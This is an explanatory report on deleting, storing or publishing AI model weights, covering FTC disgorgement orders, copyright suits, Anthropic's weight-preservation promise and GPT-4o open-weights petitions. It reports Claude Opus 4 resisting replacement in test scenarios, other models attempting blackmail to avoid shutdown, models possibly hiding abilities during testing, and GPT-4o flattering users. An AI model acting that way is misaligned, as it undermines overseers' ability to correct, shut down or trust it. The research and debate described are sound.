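Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off, and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms* quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the agency's acting chair, calling the result "a novel algorithmic disgorgement remedy".

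The FTC had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep algorithms that owed much of their value to the data. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who said Everalbum would instead "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The order included no fine, as LexBlog notes, so losing the models was probably the company's heaviest penalty.

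In the next case, the government accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo of marketing a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collecting their health information without their parents' permission. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc and WW International Inc*, and a court approved the order on March 3, 2022. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* reports that the FTC had never used the remedy to enforce the children's online privacy law until then.

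In 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on its shoppers. Rite Aid had to stop using the technology in its stores for five years and delete what it had built from the shoppers' images.

All three orders cover models that a company developed "in whole or in part" from the data, so a company could not keep a model by showing that most of its training data was lawful. The terms below come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the WW order as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022), and the FTC's *Decision and Order* on Rite Aid.

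| Company | Data that made a model subject to deletion | Deadline | Proof the company had to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Biometric information from users of the Ever app | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW and Kurbo | Personal information collected from children through Kurbo | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | Photos and videos of shoppers from its face recognition system | 45 days | Sworn statement, plus any replies from third parties that held copies |

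The FTC relied mainly on the companies' word. Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had deleted the models, and to report on its compliance a year later. The agency promised to publish that report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. FTC staff could also demand records, interview willing employees, and pose as customers, but the order did not require an independent engineer to search the company's computers.

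Public attachment had little chance to obstruct deletion in these cases. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that Everalbum had already closed the Ever app on August 31, 2020. Its business customers dealt with Paravision, a face recognition company that kept operating. Rite Aid used its system to watch shoppers, who had no reason to miss it.

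### A remedy out of favor

The Trump administration has since discouraged orders that restrict AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. In December 2025 the agency set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower approach since then, in which the agency still pursues companies that lie about their AI's abilities but is less willing to act over the abilities themselves.

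A more recent deletion followed the FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company. In 2014, OkCupid had given users' photos to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the settlement imposed no civil penalty and mainly banned misleading users about their data. On April 7, Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency that it had deleted the data. It later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the data.

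Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* puts the number of photos at 3 million. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. In this case, political pressure favored deletion. Lori Trahan, the Democratic representative whose office received the confirmation, welcomed it and complained that the FTC had settled for too little.

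### Lawsuits over language models

Copyright owners have asked for much larger models to be destroyed. US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of items used to reproduce them. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporated its articles. By December 2026, there was no public sign that a court had granted this request or a similar one against another major chatbot developer.

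To win such an order, a copyright owner would probably have to show that the model itself infringes, for instance because it contains a copy of the work. A company's misuse of books before or during training might not be enough. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over pirated books, the judge found that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) notes that he left open whether pirating books specifically for training could be fair use.

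On July 20, 2026, a court gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which is about $3,000 before fees for each of roughly 482,000 works. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The settlement doesn't cover claims about Claude's outputs, future conduct or books missing from the agreed list, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), so other copyright owners could still sue and ask for more.

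Authors are also still suing Meta, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta won earlier on fair use, but the court let the authors add a claim that Meta uploaded their books while using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. If they win on that claim, Meta will be liable for sharing the books, which would be a weak reason to destroy a model trained on them.

The law could still change. In October 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately.

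People who sue over harm to users can ask for a remedy short of destroying a model's weights. In December 2024, two Texas families asked a court to take Character.AI offline until the company had fixed the dangers they alleged, which would have been a suspension. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others.

### Finding every copy

Suppose a developer decides, or a court orders it, to destroy a model with a trillion weights. If each weight takes up two bytes, one copy fills

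$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ terabytes},$$

which fits on a portable drive. The developer will have made many copies in the ordinary course of business, because each group of chips that serves the model needs its own.

Engineers first stop serving the model and erase it from the machines that ran it. They then look for the versions saved at intervals during training, compressed versions that need less computing power, and copies researchers made for their own tests. A version saved near the end of training may behave almost like the finished model, so leaving it would preserve much of what the deletion was meant to remove.

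Backups are harder to erase because companies design them to survive accidental deletion. Some are offline, and others keep deleted files for weeks or months. If the company has encrypted every stored copy, it can destroy the keys, which makes all the copies unreadable at once, including any it has forgotten. But this doesn't affect a copy that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere.

A cloud partner may hold other copies in accounts the developer cannot enter, as Amazon does for models on Bedrock. The Rite Aid order shows how a regulator can deal with outside copies. The company had 60 days to identify every third party that had received the images or any models derived from them, tell each one to delete them, and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC within ten days. However, recipients might still not comply, and the provision did not cover copies held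 by government bodies.

The developer must also decide what to do about models descended from the original. A customer's fine-tuned version may contain a full set of slightly altered weights, which would preserve most of the original's abilities. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of adjustments, which is useless without the original model. A distilled model, trained on the original's outputs, has new weights even if its answers are similar. It would not satisfy someone who wants the same model back, but it may have the original's dangerous abilities, which would be a good reason to destroy it too.

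The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" could cover some of these descendants, because developers often use an older model's outputs to help train a newer one. If a court treated those outputs as derived from the forbidden data, an order against one chatbot might extend to its successors. A company would fight such an order much harder than one that required it to delete only a retired model.

Deleting weights also leaves the developer's knowledge in place. A developer that still has the training data and code can train a similar model. LexBlog argued after the Everalbum case that large companies could rebuild a deleted model within days or weeks. This may have been true of the models it was referring to, but replacing a leading chatbot would take longer and cost far more.

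### Showing that none remains

An auditor can compute a digital fingerprint of the weight files and search the company's storage for files with the same fingerprint. This finds exact copies but misses any that were compressed, encrypted or changed by even a single weight, because those have different fingerprints. The auditor can also use access logs to find out who copied the files and where to, if the logs are complete and nobody tampered with them.

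Even a careful auditor can search only the places they know about, so it makes sense for the FTC to use sworn statements. Whoever signs one risks prosecution if they know it is false, although the statement doesn't prove that no copy remains. That risk should deter a company from quietly continuing to use a model in its business. It would do less to deter an employee who has taken a copy home, since the person signing may not know about the copy.

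A developer can delete only its own copies of a model's weights, not copies that others have stolen or downloaded after publication. Deletion can even be harmful after a theft, because the thief may then be the only one who still has the model. The developer could no longer test what the stolen model can do or check whether a proposed defense works against it.

### The case for destroying a dangerous model

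As long as the weights exist, the company has to protect them from thieves whose methods keep improving. Haggstrom objects to promises of preservation because of this danger. Deleting the weights removes the need to protect them, provided no copy has already left the company's control.

Deletion also limits what a company's future leaders can do with the model. New owners might want to sell it, a government might order the company to hand it over, or attached users might campaign for its return. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within about a day in August 2025 because it still had the weights. A company that has withdrawn a model because it is too dangerous may want to make this kind of reversal impossible while its leaders still remember the reason.

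These benefits last only until someone trains another model with the same ability. Destroying an unusually capable model might delay that by years if competitors are far behind, or by only weeks if they are close. If Anthropic's tests of rival models in June 2026 were right, destroying Fable 5 would have removed little of the ability that the jailbreak exposed.

### The case against

The Fable 5 episode also shows the risk of a hasty decision. The government lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them. If it had ordered the weights destroyed in the first week, Anthropic would have had no model to restore after adding the new safeguard.

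Destroying weights can destroy evidence too. A saved conversation shows what a chatbot wrote once, but an expert with the weights can run the same conversation hundreds of times and measure how often the model gives a harmful answer. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o might need such tests, and so might OpenAI in its defense. The Everalbum order let Everalbum keep material that it had to preserve for pending litigation, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and confirm its deletion within 30 days after the duty ended.

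Researchers would lose the chance to find out why a model went wrong. They might want to examine its internal workings, or test a new method for detecting deception on a model they already know deceives people. Published transcripts are a poor substitute, because they cover only the questions someone thought to ask. This research might be more useful the more dangerous the model is, but the risk of keeping the model also rises.

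Some people think deletion could wrong the model if AI systems can have interests, though nobody has established that current models do. A stored model is not running and presumably experiences nothing, so deletion could harm it only by preventing it from running again. Storage is cheap enough that a small chance of this harm may justify keeping an ordinary model, but that chance is a much weaker reason to keep a model that might help kill large numbers of people.

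A company could reduce the danger without destroying the weights by encrypting them and dividing the key among, say, five custodians, any three of whom could unlock them together. A thief would then need more than the files, and a new chief executive could not restore the model alone. But three custodians might still give in to pressure from a government or the public. The suggestion made in reply to Haggstrom was to store the weights offline for a limited time before deleting them. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, this seems better than deleting the weights immediately or promising to keep them forever, provided the period also covers any litigation. If the company cannot store the weights securely for that long, it makes more sense to destroy them immediately.

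### No confirmed deletion of a popular chatbot

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a company destroying the weights of a widely used chatbot. Companies may have deleted old models without announcing it. Only Clarifai's own statements confirm that it deleted its face recognition models, and few members of the public could have formed a bond with those models.

Nobody has therefore observed how attached users respond to weight deletion in a comparable case. The lack of known protests doesn't mean that users would accept deletion, because no deletion has been announced for them to protest. The grief over GPT-4o doesn't establish how users would respond either, since they were reacting to losing access.

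## Developers' promises to keep the weights of retired models

No developer is known to have destroyed a popular chatbot's weights, but only Anthropic has made a prominent public promise to keep them. On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to storing the weights of its released models after retirement. It also promised to interview each model it retires and keep a record of the answers. Storing the weights allows Anthropic to bring a retired model back, but the commitment does not require it to do so.

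### The terms of the promise

The promise covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and, "moving forward", any that it deploys for "significant internal use". Anthropic doesn't define "significant", though daily use by its engineers would presumably count. The announcement doesn't mention versions saved partway through training or customers' fine-tuned versions. Claude Mythos Preview is a borderline case, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. If that was not a public release, the promise covers it only if Anthropic's own staff made significant use of it.

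Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Mowshowitz objects that this ties the models' survival to that of one business, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes. The announcement doesn't cover bankruptcy, when creditors might want to sell the weights, or a takeover, after which a new owner might argue that the company that made the promise no longer exists.

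When Anthropic deprecates a model, it will also write a post-deployment report and store it with the weights. For the report, staff interview the model in one or more sessions about its development, use and deployment. They take particular care to record any preferences about how the company should develop and release future models. Anthropic does not commit to acting on these preferences or to publishing the report. Mowshowitz defends the company's decision not to commit to acting on them, arguing that nobody can sensibly promise to honor requests they haven't heard. After a few interviews, he thinks, the company could identify some choices that it can safely leave to the model.

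These promises give users no right to access retired models. Anthropic said it was exploring ways to keep selected models publicly available after retirement as the cost of doing so falls. On its deprecation page, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but it doesn't name a model or a date.

The announcement specifies no auditor and no penalty for breaking the promise, and a statement on a company's website probably isn't a contract that users can enforce. A regulator might treat a broken promise as deception, as the FTC did when it accused Everalbum of keeping photos it had promised to delete. But someone outside Anthropic would first have to find out that the weights were gone. The announcement also doesn't cover court orders to delete a model, which Anthropic would have to obey despite its promise.

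### Anthropic's four reasons

One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping the weights is that retiring a model harms users who value it. Anthropic writes that each Claude model has "a unique character" and that some people find a particular model especially useful or compelling even when a newer one is more capable. Storing the weights does little for these people in the short term, because they still lose the model on the day it retires, although it could return later.

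Retirement also prevents researchers from comparing a model with its successors or testing new ideas on it. If Anthropic keeps the weights, its own staff can load the old model again, but researchers elsewhere still need the company's permission.

Anthropic lists safety first among its reasons for keeping the weights. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested it in fictional scenarios in which the company was about to take it offline and replace it. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it sometimes took harmful actions. Haggstrom mentions related simulations in which models from several developers attempted blackmail and murder to avoid a shutdown.

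Anthropic trains its models to respond to retirement more calmly, but it also wants to make retirement itself less alarming to them. A model that has learned its weights will be kept may see replacement as less final and see less reason to do harm to prevent it. This is plausible, but the announcement reports no test of whether telling a model about the promise changes its behavior. A model might also object to being taken out of use, which storing its weights doesn't prevent.

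Haggstrom objects that if developers must choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI into dangerous behavior, they should not have built and released that AI. His objection is weaker against keeping weights, because storing them is cheap and benefits users and researchers even if no model ever resists a shutdown. But concern about provoking an AI could later support more expensive demands, such as never retiring a model.

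The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Simon Willison, the programmer who had written about GPT-4o's sudden removal, called the two reasons related to model welfare "bizarre science fiction" in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz. Willison sees a current language model as a collection of numbers that keeps no memory between uses and that companies copy and discard a billion times a day. He still fully supports archiving weights.

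A reader of Mowshowitz's post answered that people with permanent amnesia who can't form new memories are in a similar predicament to a language model. The reader was agnostic about whether language models have experiences, and the comparison suggests only that a lack of memory doesn't rule them out. Mowshowitz himself argues that future models will learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones, and will form expectations about how people will treat them. A developer that wants cooperative models therefore has a reason to treat old ones well, even if they aren't conscious.

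### Why storing a model is cheap and serving it is not

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, since each extra model it serves adds to its costs. Storing an extra model also costs money, but far less.

Take a model with a trillion weights, which fills about two terabytes. Suppose a company keeps three copies for safety and pays $20 a month for each terabyte. To serve the same model, it must hold at least one copy in the memory of its AI chips. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need

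$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ gigabytes}}{200 \text{ gigabytes per chip}} = 10 \text{ chips}.$$

The table assumes that each chip costs $3 an hour, whether or not anyone sends a request. It applies its assumed prices to one model and to 20 of the same size. Anthropic's deprecation page listed 20 retired models by early December 2026, counting each dated version separately.

| | One model, per year | Twenty models, per year |
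|---|---|---|
| Storing three copies | $1,440 | $28,800 |
| Keeping one copy ready to answer | $262,800 | $5,256,000 |

In this example, serving a model costs about 180 times as much as storing it. The ratio is more informative than the totals, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models and the older ones may be much smaller. The serving figures are a minimum, because one copy can answer only a limited number of people at once, and the chips need memory for the conversations as well as the weights.

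The example leaves out engineers' time. Mowshowitz divides the cost of serving an old model into two parts: keeping it working as the company's systems change, and answering requests as quickly and reliably as customers expect. To answer quickly, the company must leave chips idle between requests. Loading the model only when someone asks for it would save chips but make users wait. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should keep its major models available even if access is expensive and the service somewhat worse. Someone who wants to talk to an old favorite might accept a delay of several minutes, which would make the model useless to a business.

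### Asking a model about its own retirement

Anthropic tried out its interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, the popular name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before retiring the model in October 2025. The model's answers about its retirement were "generally neutral" but included requests that Anthropic standardize the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. In response, Anthropic wrote a standard interview procedure and published a trial support page on switching models.

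Some people who knew Sonnet 3.6 well didn't believe the neutral answers. In the reactions Mowshowitz collected, one user said the copies they had spoken to responded to the news like someone hearing a fatal diagnosis. Another proposed bringing in outside interviewers, because recent Claude models seemed more reserved with Anthropic's employees. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies language model behavior, said that Sonnet 3.6 tended to give neutral answers on confusing or uncomfortable subjects, and that it expressed strong preferences for continuing only once it was in a sustained relationship, usually with one person.

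Mowshowitz doubts that the emotional answers are any more genuine than the calm ones, because a user can steer a model toward drama as easily as an employee can steer it toward restraint. He recommends combining interviews by many people. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context, whether it believes the interview is legitimate, and how much it trusts the company.

Training makes the answers even harder to interpret. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (April 2026), Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it on how to answer them. He didn't know how this had happened, and Anthropic was investigating. If a company has trained a model to sound content, the model's calm answers in a retirement interview are weak evidence of anything except that training.

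Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight wrote the unfinished essay for Anima Labs, a research group that Janus co-founded, though the group didn't review it before publication. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, and that this has done some harm to their thinking and emotions. But Anthropic has said that it trains models to respond to retirement more positively, which would also lower their aversion if it worked. The difference between generations doesn't show which explanation is right.

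### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic announced on June 30, 2025, that it would retire Claude Opus 3, which it had released in March 2024. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, after about six months' notice, three times the minimum it promises. Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

On February 25, according to a copy of the announcement, Anthropic said that every paying claude.ai subscriber could still use Opus 3 and that software developers could apply for API access, which it said it would grant liberally. Anthropic counted Opus 3 as retired, but in practice this was closer to an access restriction than to a retirement. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that a retired Anthropic model normally disappears from public use and only its weights remain inside the company.

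Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and employees were fond of it, and partly because researchers found it interesting. The company describes the model as honest, emotionally sensitive, and given to philosophical monologues and playful phrases. It also calls Opus 3 its most aligned model at the time of release, meaning the one that behaved most as the company intended.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with its own retirement but hoped that its "spark" would survive in future models. It also expressed interest in continuing to write, outside conversations with users, about subjects it chose. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model accepted enthusiastically.

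Anthropic started a newsletter called *Claude's Corner*, where it planned to publish weekly essays by the retired model Claude Opus 3 for at least three months. Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* gives the first essay's title as "Greetings from the Other Side (of the AI frontier)". Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists a later one called "Grappling with authenticity and purpose in an uncertain existence". Anthropic's staff review the essays and post them by hand. They don't edit them, and they set a high bar for refusing to publish one. The company says that Opus 3 doesn't speak on its behalf, and admits that the arrangement may sound whimsical.

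The essays cost little compared with keeping the model available. They also do much less for attached users, who can read what Opus 3 writes but can't take part. For those users, the important decision was to keep Opus 3 on claude.ai.

Attachment seems to have influenced that decision, since Anthropic named the model's popularity as one of its reasons. But Anthropic didn't mention a campaign or a threat to cancel subscriptions, and it kept to its January date. It may have wanted to please its customers and help researchers. Without evidence of pressure, the continued access looks more like a voluntary concession than obstruction.

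Anthropic didn't say how long Opus 3 would remain available, and it didn't commit to doing the same for every later model. By the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its deprecation page lists no special access for any of them, but it also omits the exception for Opus 3, so it's unclear from the page whether Anthropic made similar exceptions for other models.

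### A second version of the promise in 2026

The original commitment had the same wording in October 2026 as in January, but by October Anthropic had also put a version of it in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. The Decoder reports that the constitution contains several commitments from Anthropic to Claude, including a pledge to keep the weights of deployed models for as long as the company exists.

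This version appears to allow exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete a model. If so, the exception covers court orders, which the original announcement left out. It wouldn't clearly cover a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous to keep, unless the company counted that as an extreme case. The constitution is also narrower in scope, since Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

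The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or replace it, and Anthropic promises to keep the weights of the models it retires. If Mowshowitz is right that models learn from how developers treated their predecessors, breaking that promise by deleting a retired model's weights could make later models less willing to trust the company, even if no user noticed.

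### What other developers have said

OpenAI doesn't appear to have a general public policy on keeping the weights of retired models. Sam Altman seems to have said in 2025 that the company would keep the weights of GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, but that doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping those of other models.

In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an independent developer called Lify asked what happens to a model's weights when OpenAI retires it. Lify wanted disclosure rather than continued access, and argued that GPT-4o belongs to the historical record because so many people first got used to AI through it. Lify asked OpenAI to publish a policy on weights and, before retiring any major model, to document it and let researchers and the public comment. There is no sign that OpenAI answered. Some of GPT-4o's admirers made a similar request.

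OpenAI still has the two GPT-4o snapshots that were due to run in the API until January 2027. It may well have also stored the version that attached users knew from ChatGPT, since storage is cheap, but it has not publicly assured them that it did.

It is less clear what Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have said about keeping weights. When Anthropic made its promise, Mowshowitz wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. In April 2026, he wrote that Anthropic was the only major developer trying to address model welfare. He follows the industry closely, but these are one person's impressions, and a company could keep weights for research without caring about model welfare. His remarks don't establish that the other three companies have made no statement, let alone that they delete old models.

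A promise to keep a model's weights would matter less if the developer had already published them. People who downloaded the weights of Meta's Llama models, for example, can keep them even if Meta deletes its own copies.

### More access or tighter storage

Anthropic's critics disagree about what is wrong with the promise. Starlight opposes Anthropic's approach to retirement and sees retiring older models as disrespectful to them. The promise also offers little to many attached users, because a company that can restore a model may never do so. Even if it did, it might take years, and by then users might have built their work and habits around something else.

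The simplest way to guarantee access would be to publish the weights. Mowshowitz thinks it unreasonable to expect this of Anthropic, because the weights would reveal valuable trade secrets. He and Janus also doubt that publication would be good for the models, since anyone could then alter a copy or use it cruelly. Janus suggested letting a trusted third party serve the old models. This would protect most of the trade secrets, but another organization would then have to guard the weights.

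Haggstrom, by contrast, worries that Anthropic might keep weights it ought to destroy. He argues that testing a model before release can't rule this out, because a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do. People have also kept finding new abilities in models for months after release.

More access would make theft easier, because a model in service runs on many networked machines, while a stored one can be kept offline. The harm from a theft depends on the model. By late 2026, Opus 3 was far behind the best models, so a thief would gain few dangerous abilities from it, and Anthropic would mainly lose trade secrets. A stolen copy of Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, could do much more harm.

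Anthropic could reduce this conflict by setting different terms for different models. It could make old and relatively weak models easier to use, and define in advance which dangerous abilities would end the promise to keep a model's weights. Most attached users would lose nothing from this exception, and it would be easier to defend than a promise to preserve every model if the company had to break that promise in an emergency.

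## Campaigns to release the weights of retired models

If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, people who miss the model could run it themselves or pay another company to run it, whatever OpenAI decided later. A promise to store the weights wouldn't let them do either. Some users have campaigned for publication since at least early 2026, and OpenAI has not publicly answered them.

### From access to weights to a promise not to delete

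The signers of the largest petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, want continued access to the model in ChatGPT and the API. According to 量子位, supporters began collecting signatures in April 2025, months before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* instead dates the petition to that first removal. In September 2025, after users discovered OpenAI's safety router, another petition demanded that the company stop passing off other models as GPT-4o.

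Calls for the weights grew louder in January 2026, when OpenAI announced the final retirement. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition created on February 1, asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights and architecture under a license for non-commercial research. On February 10, the #keep4o movement demanded text-only weights for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which would leave out GPT-4o's voice and images. It argued that if OpenAI found these models obsolete and too expensive to run, the company should place them in the "public commons". The movement gave OpenAI two days to agree to this and its other demands, and threatened mass cancellations if the company refused.

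At the end of July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organization, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 license, which would let anyone use, change and sell the model. The coalition added that if OpenAI hadn't decided about a release, it could first promise publicly not to delete the model.

At about the same time, over the last weekend of July, OpenAI signed an industry letter defending open weights in general, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Signing it evidently didn't commit the company to releasing GPT-4o.

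On October 7, a longtime supporter of GPT-4o who posts as BlueBeba proposed "archival open weights", a plan in which OpenAI would adopt a policy for archiving retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable license. BlueBeba asked only for the finished model, not the training data, the training process or OpenAI's internal tools, and compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. BlueBeba also accused OpenAI of retiring the model as obsolete while treating it as valuable enough to withhold forever.

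The demands overlapped, although 量子位 describes each as smaller than the last. *Save GPT-4o* already contained the words "Do not delete the 4-series" in February. In May, the #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) still put restored access first, with a paid add-on and a daily usage limit as the alternative.

Publishing the weights is a smaller request than restoring access only because OpenAI wouldn't have to serve the model. Once the weights were public, the company could never take them back. Promising not to delete them would be a much smaller commitment, and it would give nobody outside the company access.

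By early December 2026, there was no sign that OpenAI had made even this promise. It may want to avoid a commitment that a court could force it to break, since the New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models. The company may also see no benefit in reopening an argument that most of its customers have forgotten.

### What the signature counts can show

On October 11, 2026, the petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures and *Save GPT-4o*, which asked for the weights, had 472. The first total is about fifty times the second, but other petitions make it doubtful that fifty times as many people wanted access as wanted the weights.

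Jacqui Damore's petition *Open Source GPT-4o* calls for an open license so that people can run the model on their own machines. Foster's *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models by Open-Sourcing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1* asks for the final versions of both models to be released under Apache 2.0. Two smaller petitions are about access. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* asks for a "Classic Mode", and *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* asks OpenAI to stop routing GPT-4o's users to GPT-5.

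| Petition | Main demand | Signatures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT* | Access | 21,900 (February 17); 23,689 (May 22); 23,930 (October 11) |
| *Open Source GPT-4o* | Weights | 1,234 (February 14); 1,966 (May 12) |
| *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access* | Access | 1,196 (June 20) |
| *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* | Access | 513 (June 17) |
| *Save GPT-4o* | Weights and no deletion | 463 (May 22); 472 (October 11) |
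| *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* | Weights | 255 (May 16) |

Damore's petition for the weights has more signatures than either of the smaller petitions for access, so the largest petition may owe its size more to its age and publicity than to its demand. It had been collecting signatures for about nine months before *Save GPT-4o* existed, and GovTech and other outlets reported its total. People who heard about the protest in the news would naturally have signed the petition mentioned there.

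Damore's petition had 1,234 signatures the day after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, when interest was at its height, and the count grew by 59% in the next three months. Damore created the petition in August 2025 but has since revised the text to cover the February retirement, so early signers may have signed a different version.

Two of the petitions have counts from the same two days, which allows a fairer comparison. On May 22, Change.org's topic page *4o* showed 23,689 supporters for the largest petition, and *Save GPT-4o* had 463. Between then and October 11, the largest gained 241 signatures and *Save GPT-4o* gained 9:

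$$\frac{23{,}689}{463} \approx 51 \qquad\qquad \frac{241}{9} \approx 27$$

The gap in new signatures was thus about half the gap in totals, though nine signatures are too few for a precise ratio. This comparison still favors the older petition because it was already famous. Both campaigns had nearly stopped growing. The largest petition gained about 19 signatures a day from mid-February to late May, and fewer than two a day after that.

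The latest totals for the six petitions add up to 28,332 signatures, but this overstates the movement's size because one person could sign all six. If everyone who signed a smaller petition also signed the largest, only 23,930 people took part. Many who signed for access may have wanted the model back in any form and signed the first petition they saw, so their signatures don't show that they opposed releasing the weights.

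### A published model in all four forms

Larch, the invented model from the start of this report, illustrates how publishing weights affects each way of shutting down a model. Suppose its developer publishes the weights in February, a month after launch, and thousands of people download them.

When the developer suspends Larch in March over the leak of users' conversations, other companies keep running their copies. Those copies do no harm, because the fault is in the developer's own software. If the fault were in the weights, the developer could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it.

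GPT-4o had a fault of this second kind. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and agree even with plainly dangerous decisions. The company was able to withdraw the update within days because it controlled the servers behind ChatGPT. If people had downloaded that version, some would probably still be using it.

When the developer limits security work to vetted firms in June, the restriction covers only its own service. Anyone with a copy of Larch can use it to look for security holes, and if it refuses some requests, they can train it further until it complies.

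When the developer retires Larch the next year, attached users can move to another host. Moving takes some effort, but they no longer have to persuade the developer to reverse the retirement. The developer later deletes its own files, but it could download the model again, like anyone else.

The license gives a developer some legal power over other people's copies. Under a non-commercial license, the developer could sue a company that sold access to the model. Apache 2.0 allows such sales, and the permission is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. A government could also order large hosting sites to remove the files, which would stop casual users but not people who already had a copy on a private drive. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained the high standard for release by writing, "This one can't be deprecated" (The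 Decoder).

### The campaigners' case

The opensource4o coalition argues that GPT-4o is safe enough to publish, citing OpenAI's August 2024 system card, which rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. But those ratings are seven months older than the version the coalition wants. The card also rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text as borderline medium risk, and the complaints of the families suing OpenAI have more to do with persuasion than with hacking.

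A comparison with other open models supports the coalition better. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that reportedly matches Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on benchmarks. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had by then joined OpenAI, called open release a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but said he might accept it for models with Kimi K3's level of added risk. Someone planning a cyberattack would have little reason to choose GPT-4o over Kimi K3.

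Publishing the weights would also let outside researchers study GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission. They could investigate why it appealed to people so strongly, or whether the traits that comforted some users harmed others. Foster also wants OpenAI to publish the tests it used to evaluate the models, so that others could repeat them.

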